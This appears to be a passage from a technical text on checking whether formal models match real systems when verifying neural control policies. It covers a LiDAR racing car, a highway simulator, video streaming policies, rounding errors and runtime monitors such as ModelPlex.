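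The car started anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide in the middle of a hallway. The property to verify was that it stayed at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take the first turn and get about halfway down the next hallway. The researchers used their tool Verisig, which computes bounds on all the states the car can reach. They divided the starting strip into pieces 0.5 cm wide, or 0.2 cm where the bounds became too loose, and each piece took 1 to 2.5 hours on average. The network took only about a tenth of that time. The LiDAR model was harder because a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls, and the tool had to follow both cases.

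Verisig completed the proof for seven of the twelve policies. The researchers then ran each policy in a real hallway of the same dimensions, ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. They counted a run as safe if the car hit no wall, which is more lenient than the 0.3 m clearance required in the proof. DDPG and TD3 in the table are the training algorithms. TD3 is a variant of DDPG designed to train more stably.

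| Algorithm | Neurons in each of two layers | Policy | Proof | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 1 | Completed | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| DDPG | 64 | 2 | Completed | 9/10 | 2/10 |
| DDPG | 64 | 3 | Unfinished | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 1 | Unfinished | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 2 | Unfinished | 7/10 | 4/10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 3 | Unfinished | 9/10 | 0/10 |
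| TD3 | 64 | 1 | Completed | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 2 | Completed | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 3 | Completed | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 1 | Completed | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 2 | Completed | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 3 | Tool crashed | 9/10 | 9/10 |

With the surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs (91%) were safe, compared with 76 (63%) when they were uncovered. The first policy in the table crashed in every uncovered run despite its proof.

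The model's LiDAR formula was at fault. When a reflective surface deflects a ray, the scanner registers open space where there is a wall. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays at random near the turn. In those simulations, 24% of runs were safe with the first DDPG policy and 75% with the first TD3 policy. The researchers couldn't eliminate every deflection in the covered hallway, and the remaining ones caused crashes there too. They tried to train a policy that tolerates missing rays but failed.

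They conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving when the environment resembles the model. But in the covered hallway, the verified policies were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the others in 45 of 50 (90%), so having a proof made no visible difference. Perhaps all twelve policies were about equally good in the model, since an unfinished proof doesn't mean that a policy is unsafe there.

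In the uncovered hallway, safety depended far more on the training algorithm than on whether a policy had been verified. TD3 policies were safe in 54 of 60 runs and DDPG policies in 22 of 60. The two verified DDPG policies were safe in only 2 of 20 runs. Their proofs needed the 0.2 cm pieces, which the researchers read as a sign that a policy may be more sensitive to its inputs. The five verified TD3 policies needed only 0.5 cm pieces and were safe in 45 of 50 runs. But the difficulty of the proof is at best a hint of how safe a policy will be, because two DDPG policies that Verisig could not verify at all were safe in 8 of 10 runs each.

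A tester could have found the fault without driving, by parking the car at several measured positions in the uncovered hallway and comparing each of the 21 readings with D/cos φ. A reading of 5 m where the formula gives 3.46 m violates containment under any reasonable tolerance.

### A learned model of the missing rays

Letting any ray go missing at any time would add this fault to the model, but with 21 rays it would also allow about two million patterns of missing rays at each step, most of which never occur. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps the geometric formula and adds a neural network trained to predict which rays will go missing because the surroundings deflect them. The network's inputs are the car's position and heading and the ideal scan. The model replaces each reading predicted to go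 missing with the maximum range.

The researchers used 115 recorded runs from the 2019 experiments as training data. The recordings contained no positions, so the researchers estimated them from the scans and the driving equations. They also trained a second network, a denoiser, which turns a faulty scan back into an ideal one before the policy receives it.

Verisig proved that, with both networks in the loop, the second of the small TD3 policies takes the right-hand turn safely from anywhere in the 20 cm strip. The proof needed 8,236 pieces that averaged about three hours each, for a total of roughly 2.8 years of computation, which the researchers ran in parallel.

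This proof uses a much better model, but there is little evidence that it covers the real car. The noise network in the proof predicted all 21 rays correctly in 87% of the scans used to train it. A 7-second run contains 70 scans, so on average about nine fall outside the model. The resulting steering error was small on average but sometimes reached the full steering range of 30°.

As another check, Waite and colleagues simulated all twelve policies with the noise network and without the denoiser. The simulated share of safe runs was often close to the real one, but it was an overestimate for the second large DDPG policy, at 88% compared with 40% in the hallway. They left hardware tests of the combined system for future work. They describe all twelve original policies as verified, although the 2019 results list completed proofs for only seven.

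A noise network that makes a single prediction for each state doesn't allow for that prediction being wrong. The modeler could have the model allow both "missing" and "present" for any ray where the prediction is uncertain, and test the result on new recordings. This would bring the model closer to containment, but Verisig would have more cases to analyze.

### A highway simulator and its specification

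In the highway study by Prebet and colleagues, the formal model came from a written specification, and the policies were trained in highway-env, a simulator that was supposed to implement that specification. The policies never passed verification, but the study exposed several differences between the model and the simulator.

The researchers considered a car that follows another in a single lane. The car ahead may brake as hard as physically possible at any moment. The following car must act at least once every T seconds, and it can rely only on a weaker braking force. Using the theorem prover KeYmaera X, they proved that any policy avoids collisions, for trips of any length, if its actions satisfy a set of inequalities. The central inequality is

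x + v²/(2b) + L < x′ + v′²/(2B).

Here x and v are the position and speed of the following car, x′ and v′ are those of the car ahead, L is the length of a car, b is the braking the following car can rely on, and B is the hardest braking of the car ahead. The condition means that if both cars braked to a standstill now, they would not touch. Before a policy coasts or accelerates, there must also be enough room to do so for T seconds and then brake.

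The first mismatch was in the meaning of the actions. In the specification, "brake" slows the car down. In the simulator's default setting, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller then adjusts the car's speed toward the target. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore responds to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. The proof did not apply to this system, so the researchers switched the simulator to direct commands for braking, coasting and accelerating and trained a new network.

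This network did well in the simulator. A solver then searched for every region of states in which the network's action violated the inequalities, and the researchers started simulations from those regions. They ran the simulations with the simulator's ordinary traffic and, separately, with a car ahead making an emergency stop.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars covered by the query | 2 | 2 to 5 |
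| Regions with an unsafe action | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Solver time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Crashes found in ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found with an emergency stop ahead | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The first network crashed 538 times in ordinary traffic, and braking in time would have prevented every crash. It also crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs in which the car ahead always made an emergency stop and the following car had only its weaker brakes. Those runs started from random states in which a crash was still avoidable.

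Prebet and colleagues trace this to three features of the simulator. Its other cars follow a traffic model designed to study congestion, and they rarely brake hard. The policy's own car always has full braking power, although the specification allows for less. The simulator also seems to draw its starting states from a small subset of those the specification permits.

Braking power alone can make a large difference. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, the car ahead can brake at 5 m/s², and the following car can brake at only 3 m/s². Their stopping distances are 90 m and 150 m, so the following car needs an extra gap of 60 m. Training in which the following car can always brake at 5 m/s² does not teach a network to keep that gap.

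The researchers changed the training for the second network so that cars started an emergency stop with 15% probability in each control round and 80% of starting states satisfied the inequality. They also simplified the task by giving both cars the same braking power. The new network had no crashes in 1,000 random runs with emergency stops, yet the solver found more than 11,000 unsafe regions. The two results are compatible because 1,000 passed runs only limit the crash probability to about 0.3% at 95% confidence. The networks' crash totals cannot be compared directly because the second query covered more cars and different brakes.

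Some crashes seemed to contradict the proof. In 181 cases with ordinary traffic and 40 with an emergency stop, the second network's car would have crashed even if it had braked fully from the start. The simulator's time step caused these crashes. The simulator uses Euler integration, like the braking model in the first section. If it also uses the speed at the start of each step, a car braking from speed v travels about v·δ/2 too far before it stops, where δ is the time step. At ten steps per second, a car at 30 m/s behind one at 10 m/s loses (30 − 10) · 0.1/2 = 1 m of its gap, compared with 0.1 m at 100 steps per second. With finer steps, the crashes under full braking disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network's actions remained.

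### Whether the model or the simulator was wrong

Prebet and colleagues treated their model as correct and the simulator as faulty throughout, then asked whether they should have written a different model to match the simulator instead of changing the network's actions. They defended their decision by citing the written specification, but pointed out that such a document may not always exist.

Whether a mismatch endangers a proof depends on which system the proof is meant to cover. If that system is the simulator, the gentle traffic, strong brakes and narrow range of starting states do not endanger the proof, because the simulator only does less than the model allows. The "brake" command that accelerates the car, the coarse time steps and the occasional speeds outside the permitted range do violate containment.

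If the target system is a real highway, the simulator's gentle traffic is the most serious problem. Real drivers make emergency stops, which a policy trained in this simulator has hardly ever encountered. A containment test against the simulator would not reveal this, since it detects only behavior that the model lacks. To find behavior that the simulator lacks, a tester can try to reproduce the solver's counterexamples in the simulator, as the researchers did. They also prevented the first network's crashes by putting monitors around it, which the next section covers.

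### Video streaming and congestion control

Policies that manage Internet traffic are small enough to verify, and researchers usually train them in simulators or emulators. The proofs about them rest on narrow assumptions. For example, Amir and colleagues proved that Pensieve, a policy that picks the resolution of streamed video, does not choose the highest resolution after a series of slow downloads. Their appendix assumes that the video comes in four-second chunks, the viewer has four seconds of video in reserve, and each of the last eight chunks took between 4 and 15 seconds to download. Read literally, the formula also gives all eight downloads the same duration, a multiple of 0.1 seconds. Hardly any real connection would produce such a history.

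Their proof that Aurora, the congestion control policy, eventually lowers its rate under poor conditions has a similar restriction. It applies only when, in each of the last ten measurements, the sender sent data at least twice as fast as it arrived and delays stayed almost constant. The proof covers few of the conditions that occur in the field, so field data cannot easily contradict it.

Puffer, a website that streams live television, tests this kind of policy by randomly assigning each session to one of several algorithms. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) report on 458,801 streams totalling 8.5 years. They retrained Pensieve for the site, so their results are for a network related to the verified one. In its original tests, Pensieve had outperformed a simple rule that chooses the resolution according to how much video the viewer has buffered. On Puffer, playback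 stalled 0.17% of the time with Pensieve and 0.19% with the simple rule, a difference within the statistical error, and Pensieve's picture quality was lower.

This comparison is confounded, partly because Pensieve maximizes the amount of data per second, while the competing algorithms used a direct measure of picture quality. Another experiment on the same site better isolates the effect of the training environment. It tested the researchers' own algorithm, Fugu, which uses a neural network to predict how long each chunk will take to arrive. They trained one version on data from Puffer and another in an emulator that replayed recorded broadband speeds with a fixed delay of 40 ms.

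In the main trial, video streamed with the Puffer-trained version stalled only 0.12% of the time and had the best picture quality of the five algorithms. The emulator-trained version did far worse on Puffer than every other algorithm, in a comparison covering 328 days' worth of streamed video. Yan and colleagues suspect that the recorded speeds lacked the variability and rare extremes of real connections.

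The study did not verify any of these policies. But a modeler who derived the permitted download times from the same broadband recordings would probably leave out the same extremes, and a proof over that range would not cover them. These extremes matter because only 3% of the streams stalled at all, and slow connections accounted for 16% of viewing time but 82% of stalled time.

The Internet seems to differ much more from the emulator than it does from one year to the next. A version of Fugu trained on Puffer data in February 2019 and never updated did almost as well as one retrained daily. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) reports that daily retraining reduced stalls by about 4% and improved picture quality by 0.17% over almost three years. These are averages, so a new kind of connection could still have caused trouble for a few viewers.

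There is less evidence about congestion control. Yan and colleagues mention Remy, a family of computer-designed congestion control schemes that performed well in simulation but inconsistently on real networks. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), Amir and colleagues describe training Aurora with one sender, one receiver and one link, mostly with little congestion. They trained several copies to a similar average reward and found that the copies responded differently to unfamiliar conditions. Some failed to slow down when the measurements in their history differed by a factor of two or more, while others failed when the measurements exceeded a fixed value.

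A tester could check the assumptions in such proofs directly against Puffer's public logs. The logs record when each chunk left the server and when the viewer's device confirmed receiving it, so the tester can compute download times and count how many real histories satisfy the proof's conditions. The same check is useful for the single-decision queries of Zangooei and colleagues, because the user has to specify a range for every input, and logs can show how often real inputs fall outside those ranges.

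### Rounding in the deployed network

The solver and the deployed program may also compute different actions from the same input. A solver typically treats a network as a formula over real numbers, while a computer rounds the result of nearly every operation. The rounding error is usually tiny, but it can change the action when two actions have almost equal scores.

For example, suppose the braking car faces no disturbance and its policy brakes at 6 m instead of 6.5 m. The network computes a score of 0.6 − 0.1d for braking and 0 for coasting, and the policy brakes on ties. At step 2, the car is exactly 6 m away. In exact arithmetic the braking score is 0, so the car brakes and stops at 3 m, and the query for a distance of 2 m is UNSAT.

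A computer cannot store 0.1 or 0.6 exactly in binary. With 64-bit numbers, the score is about −1.1 · 10⁻¹⁶ instead of 0, so the car coasts for another half second and stops at 1 m. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding errors happen to cancel and the car brakes on time. Testing the network with 32-bit numbers would therefore not reveal the fault in a 64-bit version.

Such an error requires a near tie in a state that the car can reach. A tester can use the solver to check whether the two scores ever differ by less than the largest possible rounding error. For the original policy, they never do, because the car's distance at every step differs from the 6.5 m threshold by at least 0.45 m. If the solver finds near ties, the tester can run those inputs on the deployed hardware, or let the model choose either action there and repeat the query.

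For a policy with a continuous output, such as a steering angle, the modeler can add the largest rounding error to the action as a disturbance. None of the studies in this section traced a crash to rounding. In the example above, the highway simulator's time step produced an error of up to about a meter, many orders of magnitude larger than the rounding error in this network.

### Policies that worked on hardware

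*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, August 2026) reports two policies that passed a statistical check in simulation and then worked on real machines. One balances a pole on a moving cart, and the other flies a quadrotor to a series of points. The check simulates runs from random starting states in a defined region, with added noise if the policy is meant to handle it. If no run fails, the probability of a failure is at most 1%, with 99% confidence. By the formula in the previous section, this takes 459 passed runs.

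Each time a policy passes the check, the researchers enlarge the region of starting states and train the policy further, until they can't enlarge the region any more. The final region for the cart was about 6 times as large as the one mathematically certified for a conventional linear controller, and the final region for the quadrotor was 224 times as large.

The researchers then compared two learned policies with the linear controller on hardware, with and without a strong fan blowing at the machine. Only one of the learned policies had trained with noise in its measurements and actions. On the cart, this policy settled within 1.7 seconds from every starting position, with or without the fan, while the other learned policy took about 14 seconds or more. Both learned policies flew the quadrotor around its course even with the fan on, but the linear controller failed that test. Its certificate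 applied to a linear model that left out nonlinear effects, modeling errors and outside forces, and the researchers attribute the failure mainly to these omissions.

The hardware tests succeeded, but they do not show that the simulator contained the hardware's behavior. The training noise did not represent a steady wind, so the policies probably coped with the fan because they were robust. There were also few tests. For the cart, the paper lists six combinations of starting distance and fan setting for each policy. If each was one independent run, six successes would show only that the failure probability is at most 39%, at 95% confidence.

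Passing the check did not guarantee success either. Policies from the first stage of training had passed it for their smaller regions, but some still failed. On the cart, the first-stage policy trained without noise failed to balance the pole. On the quadrotor, both first-stage policies failed to complete the course in a more detailed simulator from the manufacturer, and one crashed.

Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for a policy to work outside its simulator. The final policies also had much more training, which could explain the result instead. None of the policies they ran on hardware had failed the check, so the experiments cannot show whether policies that failed it would have done worse.

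### Causes and tests

The table lists delay as well as the causes above, because the automotive brake bench in an earlier section took 0.14 seconds to respond to a command. To use the tests, the tester must already know where to look.

| Cause | Example | Assumption that failed | Test that would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Late brakes in the running example; brake bench | Commands take effect at once | Log the policy's commands and check the steps where they change |
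| Sensing | F1/10 car | Every ray returns the distance to the wall | Compare scans from measured positions with the formula, in the real hallway |
| Meaning of actions | "Brake" in the highway simulator | The command always slows the car | Run one step with every action at several speeds and target speeds |
| Other agents | Gentle traffic in the highway simulator | Training includes emergency stops | Replay the solver's counterexamples, and make the car ahead brake fully |
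| Initial states | Narrow range of starts in the highway simulator | Training covers all permitted starting states | Draw test starts from the whole set I used in the proof |
| Network conditions | Emulator-trained Fugu | Recorded speeds represent the Internet | Check download times in field logs against the assumed range |
| Outside forces | Linear quadrotor controller with the fan on | The linear model covers all forces that matter | Compare one-step predictions with flight logs, with the fan on |
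| Arithmetic: time step | Crashes under full braking in the highway simulator | Euler steps are accurate enough | Repeat the run with steps a tenth as long |
| Arithmetic: rounding | Braking threshold of 6 m | The program computes exactly | Ask the solver for near ties and run them on the deployed hardware |

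## Checking the model while the system runs

The conformance check has to continue while the system runs, because coverage bounds from earlier tests no longer apply once the system or its use changes. In a car, for example, brake pads wear, software updates change how a command reaches the brakes, and new owners drive on steeper roads than the testers did. A program that compares each new measurement with the model is called a monitor.

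In *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models*, Chupilko and Kamkin (2013) call this passive testing, because the monitor observes inputs and outputs but doesn't choose the inputs. They ran a reference model alongside simulated chip designs and compared the outputs as they appeared, allowing for differences in order and timing. A passive test can miss a lot. In the braking example, it tests the brakes only when the policy uses them.

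Checking the model can give an earlier alarm than checking the safety property itself. A monitor that checks the safety property would be the easiest to write, but it would raise an alarm only after the car had crossed the two-meter line.

### Deriving a monitor from a proved model

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) automatically generates monitors from models that a theorem prover has shown to be safe. In these models, a loop alternates between a controller and the physics. The controller part describes every action that the proof permits, rather than computing a single action.

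Prebet and colleagues illustrate the method with a car on a line. Its position p must stay positive, and its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The proved model permits any velocity with p + Tv > 0, so that the car cannot reach zero before the controller runs again. A clock t measures the time since the last decision. Writing p⁺, v⁺ and t⁺ for the next values, ModelPlex derives a monitor as follows:

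1. Ask whether one pass through the loop can lead from the current values to the next ones. One pass is enough, because a longer run is a chain of passes.
2. Replace each statement of the model with the condition it imposes. The controller's test becomes p + Tv⁺ > 0. The motion becomes p⁺ = p + v⁺t⁺, with 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T.
3. Eliminate any unknowns that the system doesn't measure.
4. Drop the conditions that the prover can show to be always true, and keep the rest as the monitor.

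The result for one complete pass is

p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ p⁺ = p + v⁺t⁺ ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T.

If the measured values satisfy the monitor's formula, the model has a run from the earlier state to the new one, so the safety proof also covers the new state. For this reason, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, describes the monitor as a way to finish the proof at runtime.

The braking model has an unknown to eliminate, the disturbance w. What remains is

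d⁺ = d − 0.5v ∧ max(0, v − 0.5u − 0.1) ≤ v⁺ ≤ max(0, v − 0.5u + 0.1).

This is the single-step check for recorded runs, but it no longer needs a solver, because the prover does the heavy computation in advance and the running system only has to insert numbers. The controller monitors that Mitsch and Platzer generated for a water tank, a cruise control, a robot and a speed limiter contained between 12 and 163 operators, and each took less than 24 seconds to generate.

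### Checks before and after the action

Prebet and colleagues give only the part of the formula that concerns the controller's choice:

p⁺ = p ∧ p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0.

Here the next values are those immediately after the decision, before the car has moved. Suppose the car is at 3 m and T is 0.5 s. A velocity of −4 m/s passes because 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1, which is positive. A velocity of −6 m/s fails because 3 − 6 × 0.5 = 0, and the software can replace it with zero before the car moves.

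The remaining conditions concern the environment, and the monitor can evaluate them only after the step ends. At −4 m/s, the car should be at 1 m after half a second. If it is at 0.4 m instead, the monitor raises an alarm and stopping still helps. If it is at −0.2 m, the alarm is correct but too late.

Mitsch and Platzer also describe a prediction monitor, which checks a planned action against a bounded range of departures from the model. The table compares the three monitors.

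| Monitor | When it runs | What a pass guarantees | What can follow an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before the action takes effect | The next state is safe if the environment follows the model | A safe action replaces the planned one |
| Environment monitor | After the step | The completed step was one the model allows, so it preserved safety | A fallback tries to recover |
| Prediction monitor | Before the action takes effect | The next state is safe even if the environment departs from the model by up to the assumed bound | A safe action replaces the planned one |

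The controller monitor doesn't depend on how the policy works. A retrained network needs no new proof, because the monitor blocks any action outside the permitted set. An older architecture called Simplex also switches from an unverified controller to a reliable one. According to the *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex differs from Simplex because it proves its monitors correct and checks the whole model rather than just the control decisions.

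A simulation by Mitsch and Platzer shows why the environment needs its own check. They made a water tank's controller choose an unsafe inflow, and the controller monitor caught it before the valve moved. Later, an unexpected inflow raised the level by 0.1 over a two-second cycle, in a tank whose maximum level was 1. Every command was legal, so only the monitor for the complete model raised an alarm. The fallback then kept the tank from overflowing, but only because the disturbance was small.

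### When a fallback can still help

For the car with late brakes, the environment monitor accepts every step until the policy commands full braking at 6 m. The alarm sounds half a second later, when the car is at 4 m and still moving at 4 m/s.

The policy is already braking fully, which is the obvious fallback, and the car still stops at 1 m. These brakes can't stop it any sooner, so the monitor can't prevent the violation even though it detects the fault two meters before the forbidden zone.

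Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove two theorems about what a fallback can correct. It can always correct a bad control choice, because it replaces the action before the action takes effect. It can correct an environment violation only if it acts at the start of the violating step, before there is anything for the monitor to detect.

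A designer therefore needs a separate argument that the alarm comes early enough. Let T now be the verified transition relation, and let W be a weaker relation that contains T and still holds after the fault. Let R be the set of states from which the fallback avoids all bad states under W. The fallback works if

for every state s that the model reaches under the policy π, and every s' with (s, π(s), s') in W but not in T, the state s' lies in R.

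Until the alarm sounds, every step lies in T, so the original proof covers the run. The alarm sounds in a state s' in R, and from there the fallback is safe as long as W holds. A solver can check the condition with a query that unrolls T for some steps, then W for one step, then W with the fallback in control. If W describes brakes that respond late, its state must include the previous command.

The next table applies the condition to two faults, without disturbances. The car is always moving at 4 m/s when the alarm sounds. The parking brake responds at once and slows the car at 2 m/s².

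| Fault | Fallback | First brake command | Alarm | Car stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes one step late | Full braking | 6 m | 4 m | 1 m |
| Brakes one step late | Full braking | 8 m | 6 m | 3 m |
| Brakes fail completely | Parking brake | 8 m | 6 m | 1 m |
| Brakes fail completely | Parking brake | 10 m | 8 m | 3 m |

An alarm at 6 m is early enough for late brakes but not for failed ones. For the last row, the policy has to brake briefly at the start, at 10 m. A command of 0.8 m/s² is enough, since working brakes would reduce the speed to between 3.5 and 3.7 m/s, while failed or late ones would leave it at 3.9 m/s or more. Even with the worst disturbances, the car in the last row then stops at 2.25 m. The brief braking changes the policy, so the solver has to repeat the safety query. The braking also tests the brakes only at that moment, and they may still fail later.

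### Acting on a prediction

A prediction monitor avoids the late alarm by assuming the fault before it happens. For the braking car, it could check before each action whether full braking from the next state would still keep the car at least 2 m away if the brakes were one step late.

Coasting from 10 m passes this check, but coasting from 8 m fails because the car would reach 6 m before the first brake command and could stop as close as 1 m from the obstacle. The monitor therefore replaces coasting with full braking at 8 m, and the car behaves as if its policy had the 8.5 m threshold found earlier. The disadvantage is that a car with good brakes now stops 5 m from the obstacle instead of 3 m.

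The guarantee holds only while the real system differs from the model by no more than the assumed amount. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no monitor can guarantee safety if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model. They also note that we can't infer what happens between measurements taken at fixed times without a bound on how fast the system can deviate.

Prebet and colleagues tested controller monitoring on the first of their highway networks, which had crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulated emergency stops. One version replaced every unsafe action with braking. Another, called a shield, chose the network's most probable permitted action. Neither version crashed in 1,000 such runs. The average reward, which measures driving performance, rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

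Monitoring the environment was less successful. The shield was supposed to act only while the other traffic matched the model, but the simulator departed from the model so often that this rule would have switched the shield off in most situations. Prebet and colleagues instead checked whether the car could still avoid a crash from its current state. They also had to loosen the check's speed limits because the simulator sometimes exceeded them.

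This made the shield usable, but the relaxed check reacts only after the car has left the safe region, so it gives no early warning of weak brakes or a wrong model of the car ahead. Switching protection off after a mismatch also makes little sense in operation, because a mismatch is a reason to be more careful.

### Noise, false alarms and missed alarms

With exact measurements, a ModelPlex monitor cannot accept a step that the model forbids, because the monitor's formula implies that the model has a matching run. A matching run need not imply the formula, so the monitor may reject a step that the model allows. Mitsch and Platzer also evaluate the formula with intervals that contain every possible rounding error, which can cause more false alarms but cannot make the monitor miss a violation.

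Sensor noise can cause missed alarms. Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 method accepts a pair of successive measurements if some true values within the sensor's error could explain them. This check can overlook gradual drift. Suppose an aircraft is modeled as flying at constant speed, its sensor has an error of up to 0.1, and three successive readings are 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. Each neighboring pair passes, since two readings of the same speed may differ by up to 0.2. But the first reading requires a true speed of at most 0.6 and the third requires at least 0.7, so no constant speed fits all three.

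A rolling estimator detects inconsistent readings by carrying forward the range of possible true values. For example, suppose the range is 0.4 to 0.6 after the first reading and 0.55 to 0.6 after the second. If no value in that range fits the third reading, the estimator raises an alarm. It does the same job as the whole-run query for recorded logs, but stores only one interval instead of the history. The safety guarantee assumes that the sensor never exceeds its stated error and that the controller is safe for every true value the readings permit.

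The same researchers measured the errors of their monitors in simulations with random sensor noise, using 100 runs of 50 steps for each of these two systems:

| Simulated system | Conforming steps that raised an alarm | Accepted steps that departed from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 7% | 6% |
| Train control | 2% | 0% |

With exact sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. A false alarm rate of 7% per step is too high for a fallback that stops the system. If the errors were independent, about 97% of 50-step runs would include at least one unnecessary intervention.

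Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce a 7% alarm rate to about 0.5%, again assuming independence. But the car with late brakes would be at 2 m by the time the fallback could start if it waited one more step. The rule would also never trigger for this car, because its second step follows the model again.

Some alarms are correct but harmless, for example when the brakes work better than the model predicts. In the braking example, the designer can avoid these alarms by removing the lower limit on the next speed and keeping the upper one. The worst run still stops at 2.5 m, so the query remains UNSAT, and the monitor still detects late brakes. Mitsch and Platzer use a similar idea for nonlinear models. Their monitor checks only the limits that the safety proof needs, not the exact trajectory.

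These error rates come from simulations. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to verified executable code and evaluated the controller and its monitors on commodity robot hardware. On a physical machine, the false alarm rate also depends on the uncertainty set. If a model covers 99% of normal runs, about one normal run in 100 will raise an alarm. A single alarm is then weak evidence that the system has changed, but five alarms in 100 runs would happen only about 0.3% of the time if it had not changed.

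### Predicting a violation from past runs

A monitor can also predict failures without using the system's equations. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) train a neural network to forecast the rest of a partly observed run, then use conformal prediction to bound the forecast's error. STL, or signal temporal logic, is a language for timed requirements that also gives each run a margin, which is positive if the run meets the requirement.

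Their direct method works as follows:

1. Train the predictor on some of the recorded runs and set the others aside for calibration.
2. Cut each calibration run off at the current time step, predict the rest, and subtract the actual margin from the predicted one.
3. Choose a bound C from these differences with the quantile rule for calibration runs described earlier.
4. In operation, predict the margin of the current run and subtract C. If the result is not positive, raise an alarm.

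Suppose the car's predicted closest distance is 3 m, which is a margin of 1 m. If C is 0.4 m for a failure probability of 5%, the true margin is at least 0.6 m with a probability of at least 95%. Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect method, which bounds the error of each predicted state and then computes the worst margin within those bounds.

The 5% is a share of all runs, so if only 1% of runs violate the requirement, a monitor that misses every one of them still meets the guarantee. To ensure that it misses no more than half of them, the tester would have to lower the 5% to 0.5%, which takes at least 199 calibration runs. The guarantee is also an average over possible runs and calibration sets, so it may not hold for a particular situation on the road.

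The method also assumes that the current run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, and worn or altered brakes violate that assumption. A position of 6 m and a speed of 4 m/s are normal for a car with working brakes, so a predictor trained on such cars would predict a stop at 3 m. The environment monitor detects the change half a second later. It is therefore useful to run both monitors, because an environment alarm also warns the operator that the predictor's guarantee may no longer hold.

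### Turning alarms into test cases

An alarm identifies a particular step that the model doesn't allow, so it can serve directly as a test case. To make the test reproducible, the system should save the alarm and the steps before it, including the commands, the raw sensor readings and the exact version of the policy. For late brakes, the command before the alarm reveals the missing state variable.

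When the running system does something the model excludes, the tester first looks for a sensor or timing error, then replays the saved run in the simulator. If the fault appears there, a search can start from that run to find worse faults in similar runs. If it doesn't, the simulator lacks the behavior too, and passing more simulated tests would prove little about the machine. After the modeler repairs the model, the saved run stays in the test suite so that a later revision can't exclude the behavior again unnoticed.

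Saved alarms are not a random sample of runs, so they cannot replace the independent runs needed for a coverage bound. But if the monitor records every run, including those without alarms, the recorded runs provide that sample. If the model stays fixed and no run since the last repair or software update has raised an alarm, the earlier bound for passed runs applies to the independent runs recorded since then.

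Recording how close each accepted step came to the limit is also useful. Under full braking, brakes that have lost 1% of their force leave a residual of 0.02 m/s, and brakes that have lost 4% leave 0.08 m/s. The monitor accepts both if there is no other disturbance, but an operator who plots the residuals can have the brakes inspected before the residual reaches the 0.1 m/s limit.
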